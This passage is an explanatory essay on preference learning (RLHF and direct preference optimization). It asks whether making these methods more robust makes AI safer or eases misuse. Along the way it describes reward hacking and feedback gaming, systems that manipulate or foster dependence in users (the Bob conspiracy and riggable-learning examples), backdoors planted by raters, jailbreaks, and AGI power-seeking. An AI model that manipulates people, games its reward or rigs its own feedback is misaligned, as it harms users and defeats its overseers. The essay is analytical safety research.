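# Misuse of preference learning, and whether more robust methods make machine learning safer

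## How preference learning works and the two claims about its safety

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Usually, a person picks the better of two answers to the same question, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to give more answers like the ones people picked. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where reinforcement learning means training by trial and reward. Preference learning is appealing because most people can recognise a good summary or a tactful reply, but nobody can write a formula for one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes RLHF as the foundational technique of current work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and reports that all the leading labs use it.

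*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that developers still follow. The researchers, at OpenAI and DeepMind, worked with video games and simulated robots. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons between short video clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language, training models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from the smaller preference-trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

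The 2020 paper also warned that preference learning could train models to manipulate people. Many researchers who have since worked on making the same technique more robust and cheaper argue that such improvements make AI safer.

### The training procedure

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimization. The policy is the model whose outputs the training changes. It normally starts as a language model that has learned to predict text and then, through supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good human-written examples.

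Stiennon and colleagues showed hired labellers Reddit posts, each with two summaries, and asked which summary was better. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. They gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and gave them regular feedback, until the labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Designers build their aim into the system at this stage, by telling labellers what to look for.

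**Fitting a reward model.** People cannot rate the enormous number of outputs that reinforcement learning needs, so developers train a second model to predict their ratings. This reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_0) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

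Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Training then minimises the pairwise loss:

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\Big]$$

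Here $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters and $D$ for the dataset of human judgements. The label $i$ is 0 or 1 and records which answer the person picked, so $y_i$ is the chosen answer and $y_{1-i}$ the rejected one. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

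**Training the policy.** The policy now writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score as the reward. They subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

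$R$ is the full reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The term $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives that answer, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the starting model, which has only had supervised fine-tuning. When the policy is more likely than the starting model to give an answer, the logarithm is positive and the reward shrinks. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

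Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. For any score $r$, mathematicians already knew which policy gets the most reward after the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In this formula $\pi^*$ is the best policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for $r$ and showed that every policy implies a score for each answer: $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the developer can put the implied scores into the pairwise loss and train the policy directly on the same comparisons used in RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference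 Optimization* (2025) credits the method with being much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

### One comparison, labelled both ways

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has talked to it every evening this week, and asks whether to cancel dinner with a friend so she can keep talking to it. A rater compares two answers and picks answer A, which encourages her to go to the dinner. Answer B suggests that her friend will never understand her as well as the chatbot does, and that she should stay.

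Both answers start with a score of 0, so the reward model gives A a probability of 0.5 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. One training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. With a step size of 1, A's score rises to 0.5 and B's falls to −0.5. The reward model now predicts that the rater will pick A with probability $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31.

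Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula for the best policy multiplies A's probability by $e^{0.5/0.5}$, about 2.72, and B's by $e^{-0.5/0.5}$, about 0.37. After rescaling, the policy gives A 88% of the time and B 12%. With these probabilities, the full reward $R$ is 0.22 for both answers, so moving further towards A would gain nothing. Direct preference optimization stores no scores, but a policy with these probabilities implies the same score gap of 1 between A and B.

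Now change the label, and nothing else, so that the rater picks B.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Policy gives A | Policy gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Rater picks A | 0.5 | −0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Rater picks B | −0.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 88% |

The loss falls exactly as much as before, and the policy becomes just as good at its task, which is now to keep a lonely person talking. The equations don't depend on whether the aim is good, because the aim appears in them only as the label $i$.

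The penalty limits how far a policy drifts from the starting model in any direction, so the starting model can partly offset a swapped label. If it had favoured A by 80 to 20, the swapped label would have raised B to 65% instead of 88%. But whoever runs the training also chooses $\beta$, and at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the same single comparison raises B above 99.9%, even from that 80 to 20 start.

A real run will be messier than this because it uses thousands of comparisons and a network that must generalise to prompts no rater has seen, but the symmetry still holds. In the 2017 experiments, contractors worked from a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and a different description would have produced different behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) extends the point beyond RLHF, observing that any technique for shaping a model's values could serve the values of bad actors.

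### Robustness and sample efficiency

Robustness is how well a method keeps working when something goes wrong. Calling a method robust means little without specifying the fault, and research on preference learning deals with several faults that have little in common.

Some labels are wrong because raters tire, hurry or misread. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps the reward model's confidence in any predicted choice at 95%. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) reviews benchmark tests in which two prominent methods did well only when the simulated rater made no errors. A wrong label in this sense is one that departs from what the raters as a group prefer, so the rater who picked answer B on instruction made no mistake. If one in ten of that rater's colleagues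 had qualms and picked A, a method robust to wrong labels would discount their choices and still learn to prefer B.

Another problem is overoptimization, or reward hacking. A reward model is only an approximation, so a policy trained hard enough against it will find bad answers that score well. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, address this by treating the available reward as a proxy for the true one. They consider every reward function that correlates with the proxy to a given degree on the starting policy's behaviour, and train the new policy to do as well as possible under the one that scores it lowest.

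A reward model may also have to judge unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles after learning from Reddit posts. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues handled that change well, agreeing with labellers 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). But Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, call learned reward models unreliable outside the range of their training data.

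Finally, someone may attack the system on purpose. Casper and colleagues describe a malicious rater who plants a hidden fault in the model by preferring harmful behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. Users can also attack a finished model with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its restrictions. Both kinds of attack work against the owner's aim, so protection against them is very useful when the owner means well, but it also protects a harmful aim from interference if the owner has one.

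*Key Concepts in AI Safety: Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) lists three categories of safety problem: robustness, assurance and specification. Specification concerns what the designers ask the system to do, so a bad aim, such as the swapped label, is a specification problem rather than a robustness one.

A method is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer human judgements to reach a given quality. The cost of collecting judgements varies widely. Gleave and Irving estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. For the video games of 2017, 5,000 labels took about five hours, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Developers need fewer labels if they start from a more capable model, or if they ask raters only about the pairs for which the reward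 model's predictions are least certain. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, combined uncertainty-guided questions with continual updating of both the reward model and the model it trains. With fewer than 20,000 choices by a simulated rater, this approach matched a standard method that used 200,000.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them good reasons. A doctor who uses accurate figures to convince a patient to get vaccinated is persuading without manipulating. A salesman who invents a deadline is manipulating the customer. Answer B is also manipulative because it exploits the user's loneliness and disparages her friend.

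Influencing people's preferences is not in itself a sign of misuse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems that interact with people will affect their preferences, whether or not the designers intend it. It also argues that avoiding unwanted influence is much harder than influencing people in a targeted way, which is already straightforward.

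Comparison data do not record the difference between persuasion and manipulation. If a campaign asks raters which of two messages did more to change their minds, the label is the same whether the winning message used sound evidence or a lie that the rater failed to catch. A developer who wants persuasion without manipulation has to ask a further question, such as one about accuracy, and employ raters who can answer it. Casper and colleagues point to a related difficulty for developers who never asked for persuasion. A reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what is good, and a policy can earn approval by misleading them. This is called feedback gaming, and it is a failure of the training, unlike misuse, in which the training succeeds at something harmful.

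Dependence, in which a person relies on a system and finds it hard to stop, can develop without any single deceptive message. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a system or institution that satisfies people's short-term preferences as part of a longer strategy to gain their trust and exploit it in ways they later regret. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for long interaction that slowly shifts a user's wishes to suit the system's objectives. Ratings would be a poor way to detect this, since a user whose tastes have shifted may well approve of the result.

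### The two claims

A method is dual-use if it can serve harmful aims as well as beneficial ones. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged in their paper's "broader impacts" statement that their techniques also enable malicious actors to "more easily train models that cause societal harm". Their examples were a model fine-tuned to be more persuasive and manipulate people's beliefs, one that induces dependence on the technology, and one that produces large amounts of toxic content aimed at particular individuals. They saw "few obvious solutions" to these problems.

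The misuse warning has force only if preference learning adds something to a propagandist's other options, such as writing instructions for an ordinary chatbot or training a model to imitate effective propaganda. One reason to expect that it does is that Christiano and colleagues designed the method for tasks in which people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it. Persuasion looks like such a task. Few people can write the message most likely to change a stranger's mind, but anyone can ask the stranger afterwards whether it did. However, the computing and labour required count against the method. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days for their largest model (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and their training data took thousands of hours of labellers' time.

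The same statement also argues that preference learning can be beneficial, and gives this as the main motive for the work. Many applications optimise simple measures that only roughly match what their designers want, as when YouTube's recommendations promoted click-bait. Learning directly from people's preferences might make such products better for human well-being. In the longer term, the statement argues, mistakes by more capable systems will be harder to spot and more harmful. It suggests that a car that imitates human drivers may be substantially less safe than one that optimises for what people want from a driver. It adds that good behaviour needs to be defined carefully where people disagree about it, and that labellers should then include members of the groups the technology affects.

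The safety claim is that making preference learning more robust and more sample-efficient also makes AI safer. Gleave and Irving give a concrete argument for this. In an earlier project with 60,000 comparisons, labellers under time pressure had favoured summaries that copied the opening sentences of an article, and the model learned to copy. A method that needs fewer labels lets developers collect a smaller set with more care. A reward model that estimates its own uncertainty would also let the policy avoid answers whose high scores are probably errors. Others state the link more broadly. Asghari and colleagues call efficient exploration a cornerstone on the path to "safe artificial superintelligence", and Liu and colleagues present their results as a step towards safer and more trustworthy systems.

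According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the underlying rationale is that training makes safer outputs more likely if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour. This requires raters who can recognise good performance and a reward model that accurately represents their preferences. Robust methods mostly help with the reward model, and do nothing to ensure that raters are instructed to reward harmless behaviour.

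The misuse warning and the safety claim can therefore both be true. Which matters more depends partly on whether the harm from AI systems comes mainly from faults that robust methods repair, or from systems that do what their owners asked. It also depends on how much those faults now hinder harmful users. Someone training a model to create dependence faces the same obstacles as a well-meaning developer: careless raters, a reward model that fails under heavy optimization, and expensive labels. A method that removes these obstacles helps both of them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own more robust reward model is dual-use.

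## What theory says about robustness and safety

The case for better reward models usually starts with a developer who means well. To conclude that better methods make AI safer overall, one also has to ask who else will use them and what else they will change. The full argument needs four premises:

1. Errors in learned rewards cause harm.
2. More robust and more sample-efficient methods reduce those errors.
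3. Most of the gain goes to benign uses.
4. Cheaper misuse and faster growth in AI capabilities do not cancel the gain.

The first two premises are technical, while the others depend on who uses AI and how quickly the field moves. Someone can therefore accept the technical premises and still reject the conclusion.

### Errors that better methods can and cannot repair

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues compare outputs that a reward model scores too highly to adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker designs to fool a neural network. The overrated outputs arise without an attacker, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. They conclude that reward models must withstand adversaries and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes.

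Casper and colleagues cite theoretical results that support this worry. Under mild conditions, developers should expect reward hacking by default, and in complex environments an approximate reward almost always leaves room for it.

The resulting errors vary in how much harm they do. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, language models often learn to produce nonsense, which is easy to spot. Casper and colleagues also describe a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Because the raters saw only flat images, the hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of reaching for it. This is more worrying than nonsense because the raters mistook it for success.

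Better methods reduce only some errors. Casper and colleagues separate problems that researchers could solve within RLHF from fundamental ones that require a different approach. The solvable problems include careless mistakes and sabotage by individual raters. But even careful people struggle to judge difficult work. In one study that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Even with unlimited correct labels, many different reward models can fit the data, including some that go wrong on new inputs.

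A reward model can fit raters' comparisons perfectly and still score the worse action higher. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always give a simple action a value of 1. They give a subtle action a value of 10 when they notice its merits, which happens 40% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The subtle action has an average value of 4, but the simple one wins 60% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that matches those percentages exactly must score the simple action higher, by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. More comparisons would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not reverse it.

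It helps to split the total error into two parts:

$$b - r = (b - a) + (a - r)$$

Here $b$ is how much an output benefits people, $a$ is how highly raters would judge it, and $r$ is the reward model's score, all on the same scale. Robust and sample-efficient methods mostly shrink $a - r$, the gap between the raters' judgement and the score. They do much less to shrink $b - a$, the gap between benefit and judgement, which can widen during training if the system can change what raters think.

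### Systems that influence their own feedback

A rater judges an answer after reading it, so the answer can influence the rater's judgement. Suppose a reader would give an honest answer 6 out of 10. A flattering answer deserves only 4 by the standards she held before reading it, but the flattery sways her and she gives it 8. The label correctly records what she thought when she was asked, so a reward model with no error will predict 8, and training will favour the flattering answer.

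*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalizes this problem. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent making a series of decisions. This model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for a step now depends on $\theta$ and is written $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the AI's action. The action can change both the world and $\theta$.

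In the paper's main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out hating such material, and rates the first exposure at −100. The exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, then showing him conspiracy theories for $H$ steps earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

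The total becomes positive at the third step, so for any horizon (the number of steps over which the system's reward counts) longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. The learning has worked correctly here, since the ratings are Bob's own and the system predicts them perfectly.

The paper proves a more general result for a person with two possible cognitive states, where the AI can cause a one-way shift from one to the other. Suppose that some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the shift than any policy can earn without it. Then every optimal policy causes the shift if the horizon is long enough, because the reward lost in causing it is limited, while the extra reward keeps accumulating. If influencing someone loses the AI 1,000 units of reward and then brings in one extra unit per step, the AI makes up the loss after 1,000 steps.

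In standard RLHF for language models, raters usually judge finished answers. The paper likens this to evaluating everything by the person's final cognitive state, which leaves even more room for manipulation. Once converted, Bob approves of his conversion, so influencing him is optimal even with a horizon of one step.

The paper compares eight possible objectives, and each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. If the system always follows the person's initial preferences, it can lock those preferences in. For example, if Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist, the system pulls him back when he starts to doubt. A short horizon rules out slow campaigns of influence but favours clickbait, which gets a good reaction at once and reduces trust later. Another objective accepts a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having the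 system do nothing. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

These examples are deliberately simple, and an incentive does not guarantee that a given training run will find a way to exploit it. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models do so. But the paper assumes that the designer already knows all of the person's possible reward functions and how they change. Estimating preferences more accurately can't solve a problem that remains even with this information.

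*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines a related problem, in which an agent learns its reward function while already acting to maximise it. The paper compares the agent to a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. In this example, success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, because banking is easier to do well in.

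If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns a fact by asking either of them. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable, because the environment alone determines which reward function is correct. But suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can now choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask, and the mother's answer pays better. Learning of this kind is riggable. For a process to be unriggable, the following quantity must be the same for every policy $\pi$:

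$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

Here $h_m$ is what has happened so far, $h_n$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $\xi$ is the agent's prior belief about its environment. $e_\rho(h_n)$ is the average of the reward functions possible under the learning process $\rho$ after that complete history. No plan of action should shift what the agent expects to learn.

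A riggable learner may choose an action that is worse under every reward function it is considering. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be correct. The child still asks her, because that gives a reward of 9, while asking the father gives only 1. Yet a would-be banker and a would-be doctor would both do better by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can show this behaviour after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

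An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets its reward for winning. Before the coin lands, the agent can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Either way, a white victory is rewarded half the time and a black victory the other half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

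Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid containing the two parents, money for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct, and compared a standard agent with one that could not influence its own learning process.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own count | Correct reward | Uninfluenceable agent |
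|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Detours to ask the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids both parents and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent can already predict the answer. It avoids asking because, under its learning rule, only an answer it has received can change its reward function, so better predictions would not help.

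The uninfluenceable agent relies on a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what people would have written. However, designers must settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

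This matters for sample efficiency because the Google DeepMind method in the previous section saves labels partly by continually updating the reward model and the policy. Such a method is not necessarily riggable in practice, because the agent in the theory plans past the point where its reward function changes, whereas ordinary RLHF rewards each answer separately and does not reward steering later labels. The danger is greater when developers train a system over long interactions with the same person, because influencing the person early in a conversation can then increase the reward later in it.

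### Three users of the same method

The effect of a better method depends on what its user is trying to achieve. A tutoring company might ask raters whether an explanation would help a pupil solve similar problems alone. Their judgements are close to a measure of real benefit, so a reward model that matches them more closely makes the tutor better. If a propagandist rates messages by how far they shift people's votes, the same technical improvement helps the propagandist do more harm.

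A third company wants to help people and trains its chatbot on their approval. This is a bad target if users approve of flattery or overconfident answers. With a poor reward model, heavy training may soon produce obvious rubbish, and the company will stop. With a more robust reward model, it can keep raising approval long after doing so has stopped benefiting users. Hendrycks and colleagues give an older example, in which some platforms maximised click-through rates as a stand-in for enjoyment and unintentionally addicted many of their users.

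It is probably true that most developers mean well, but the premise that most of the gain goes to benign uses needs more than a head count. Suppose that 95 benign developers each cause 1 unit of harm through faulty rewards, and a better method halves it. Suppose also that there are 5 malicious developers, and the method raises their chance of success from 40% to 70%. The improvement avoids 47.5 units of harm and adds 1.5 malicious successes on average. The net effect is good only if each malicious success does less harm than

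$$\frac{95 \times 0.5}{5 \times (0.7 - 0.4)} = \frac{47.5}{1.5} \approx 32 \text{ units.}$$

These numbers are only illustrative, as are the variations below.

| Assumption | Harm avoided | Extra malicious successes | Break-even harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 47.5 | 1.5 | about 32 |
| 15 of the 95 train on approval, and now do 1.5 units of harm each | 32.5 | 1.5 | about 22 |
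| Lower costs attract 5 more malicious developers | 47.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Benign developers deploy twice as many systems | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Malicious developers could have reached 60% by other means | 47.5 | 0.5 | 95 |

If the improvement leads benign developers to deploy twice as much, their total harm returns to its original level, although this leaves out the benefits of the extra systems. The other assumption that most affects the answer is what malicious developers could have done without the new method. The harm per success is probably the hardest figure to estimate. A single campaign that misled a national electorate could do more harm than the everyday faults of many chatbots.

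### Whom robustness protects

In the numerical example, robustness makes a malicious project more likely to succeed. It can also make a harmful system harder to resist once it is running. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) make this argument about defences against deliberate attack in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, with facial recognition as their main case. Security researchers usually treat anyone who interferes with a system as an adversary. But a facial recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other.

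Albert and colleagues describe several attacks that can serve good purposes. A membership inference attack reveals whether a record was in a model's training data, which could help people learn whether a company used their photograph and whether they can sue. Photographers can alter pictures of a protest so that software can't identify the people in them. When a lender uses a secret model to decide who gets credit, extracting information from it may be one of the only ways to learn whether it uses race or gender. Making systems robust to these attacks protects their owners from scrutiny.

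They also sketch how an arms race might develop. A surveillance state uses facial recognition against a peaceful protest, and the protesters cover their faces. The state adopts published methods for recognising partly hidden faces, so the protesters switch to clothing designed to confuse the software. When the state obtains a toolkit that defeats the clothing, they switch to specially printed glasses. Finally, the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. The researchers behind each technical defence could reasonably have described their work as making machine learning more secure.

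In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use a common formula in which risk depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and they treat robustness as a way to reduce vulnerability. In the protest example, however, hardening the software makes the protesters more vulnerable even as it protects the state's system, so one must ask whose vulnerability is being reduced.

The same reasoning partly applies to preference learning, where methods that resist bad labels or jailbreaks can protect a harmful owner from reluctant raters and critical users. But Albert and colleagues rely on scenarios and individual cases, and do not measure how often attacks on AI systems are justified. Their argument also applies much less to other kinds of robustness. A reward model that handles unfamiliar topics well may make a propaganda chatbot more capable, but it doesn't take away anyone's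 means of resisting it.

Albert and colleagues recommend that vendors refuse customers with poor human rights records and decline to harden systems against people such as protesters. They also suggest tools that log how customers use them and switch off when they detect misuse. They do not propose that researchers stop working on security. Their recommendations come from efforts to restrain the commercial spyware industry, where they acknowledge that voluntary measures have had limited success in stopping determined governments.

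### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

A method can also affect safety by making AI systems more capable in general, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. They regard its effect on safety as mixed, since a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage if it has a bad goal or a bad user. They therefore want safety researchers to aim for differential progress, meaning work that improves safety more than general progress would have anyway.

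Hendrycks and Mazeika give learning from human feedback as one of their main examples of work with a large externality. Training a model on people's preferences across summarisation, question answering and programming largely makes it better at those tasks, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest training on more lasting human values instead, such as moral considerations and basic goods like knowledge and friendship.

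As a practical test, they propose that researchers measure how much a method improves a specific safety goal and how much it affects general abilities, such as accuracy on a standard image benchmark. Their example is anomaly detection, the task of noticing unusual inputs. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve anomaly detection without raising accuracy much, and these count as differential progress.

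One objection is that some safety problems appear only in highly capable systems, so safety researchers need to build such systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already study many neglected problems, and can wait for others to advance capabilities. They are also sceptical of organisations that want to race ahead because they trust their own motives.

Their test can miss the potential for misuse. A method might make a model follow its trainer's wishes more exactly without raising its score on any general benchmark. Such a method would count as differential progress, but it would also help someone who wanted to train a manipulative chatbot.

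AI safety researchers have had a similar dispute about whether developing RLHF was a mistake. Critics say RLHF made language models more useful and profitable, which drew in investment and intensified the race between companies. They point to ChatGPT, whose success they attribute largely to RLHF. They also worry that RLHF hides problems and could give developers a false sense of security, because a model can stop doing things that look bad and continue doing things that look fine but aren't.

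Some of the people who developed RLHF defend it as a necessary first step, because researchers can hardly study how a system misleads its raters until they have one that learns from ratings. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, also use many of the same methods. In response to the criticism that RLHF sped up the industry, they argue that other developers would have adopted it once it became commercially important, and that ChatGPT's success owed more to a convenient interface and a stronger underlying model than to RLHF. They think training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. Critics doubt this, because RLHF gives a company finer control over what a chatbot will refuse to say.

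If others would have developed RLHF anyway, its early developers deserve less credit as well as less blame. Their work brought forward both the safety research that depends on RLHF and the commercial products. The strength of this defence therefore depends on how well researchers used the extra time. Supporters of the defence do not count every improvement to RLHF as progress on safety. They ask for a specific argument that the work addresses an important problem, such as rare but disastrous errors or tasks that human raters cannot judge.

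### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider the same tension for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that surpasses people in virtually every cognitive ability. A misaligned AGI, which has goals its designers did not intend, might take power from humanity because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. An aligned AGI does what the people in charge of it want, so alignment could prevent that catastrophe but lead to another if those people want to dominate everyone else.

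Both halves of this dilemma are open to objections. An AGI might follow many separate habits learned in training rather than one overriding goal, and so might not seek power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that training selects useful habits, and that seeking power may be one of them. They accept that such systems could pose less risk of a takeover.

The link between alignment and misuse is not logically necessary either. If developers aligned an AGI with the interests of everyone who matters morally, there would be no outsiders for it to harm. The risk of misuse also depends on how long the alignment lasts. A system whose goals match its owner's today but do not follow later changes in them is less useful for a long and complicated plan than one that keeps adjusting to what the owner wants, though the first system may drift into misalignment.

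Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung nevertheless think the trade-off is likely in practice, because people can use alignment techniques for purposes the original developers never chose. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to someone looking for dangerous information. Training it to be harmless counteracts this, but others can undo that training with a small amount of further fine-tuning. How someone can misuse a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who can send it prompts can attempt a jailbreak, whereas RLHF requires at least the ability to fine-tune it. When a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone with the resources can do either.

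They also note that the developers of constitutional AI, a variant of RLHF in which a language model supplies the feedback, acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". This is relevant to sample efficiency because replacing human labels with a model's feedback also removes some of the people who might have objected.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that a very capable AGI could help prevent its own misuse if it had a firm goal of doing so. But customers want assistants that follow instructions, and many safety researchers want systems that people can correct. A system that accepts correction from a responsible owner may also accept it from a thief or a dictator.

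They suggest that robustness may largely avoid the trade-off. Robustness research does not directly change a system's goals, so they see no equally direct way for it to lead to catastrophic misuse. They add that a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be impossible to redirect.

By this exemption, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have in mind a finished model that holds to its goals when users try to subvert it. It doesn't cover a more robust reward model, which helps a developer give the policy its goals. Such a reward model therefore belongs with the improvements to alignment techniques that they expect to increase misuse. Even a robust finished model serves its owner, as the facial recognition cases show, so it offers protection against malicious users but not malicious designers.

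Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, though they think a milder version of the trade-off may apply to current systems. Their main reason is that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any alignment techniques. This reason applies less to the next improvement in preference learning, because the basic methods are public and malicious developers can already use them.

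They are more optimistic about social measures, which they think can often reduce one risk without increasing the other. Their examples include independent risk assessments before deployment, clear liability for harm, and rules that require AI providers to know who their customers are. If such rules kept the 5 malicious developers in the earlier example at a 40% success rate, the better method would still avoid 47.5 units of harm without increasing misuse.

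## Experiments on people: training models to persuade

The 2020 warning amounts to a prediction that training a model on what changes people's minds will make it better at changing them. The largest test so far is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, adults in the UK discussed politics in writing with one of 19 language models. The studies had 76,977 participants in total, but many people joined more than one study, so there were 42,357 individuals.

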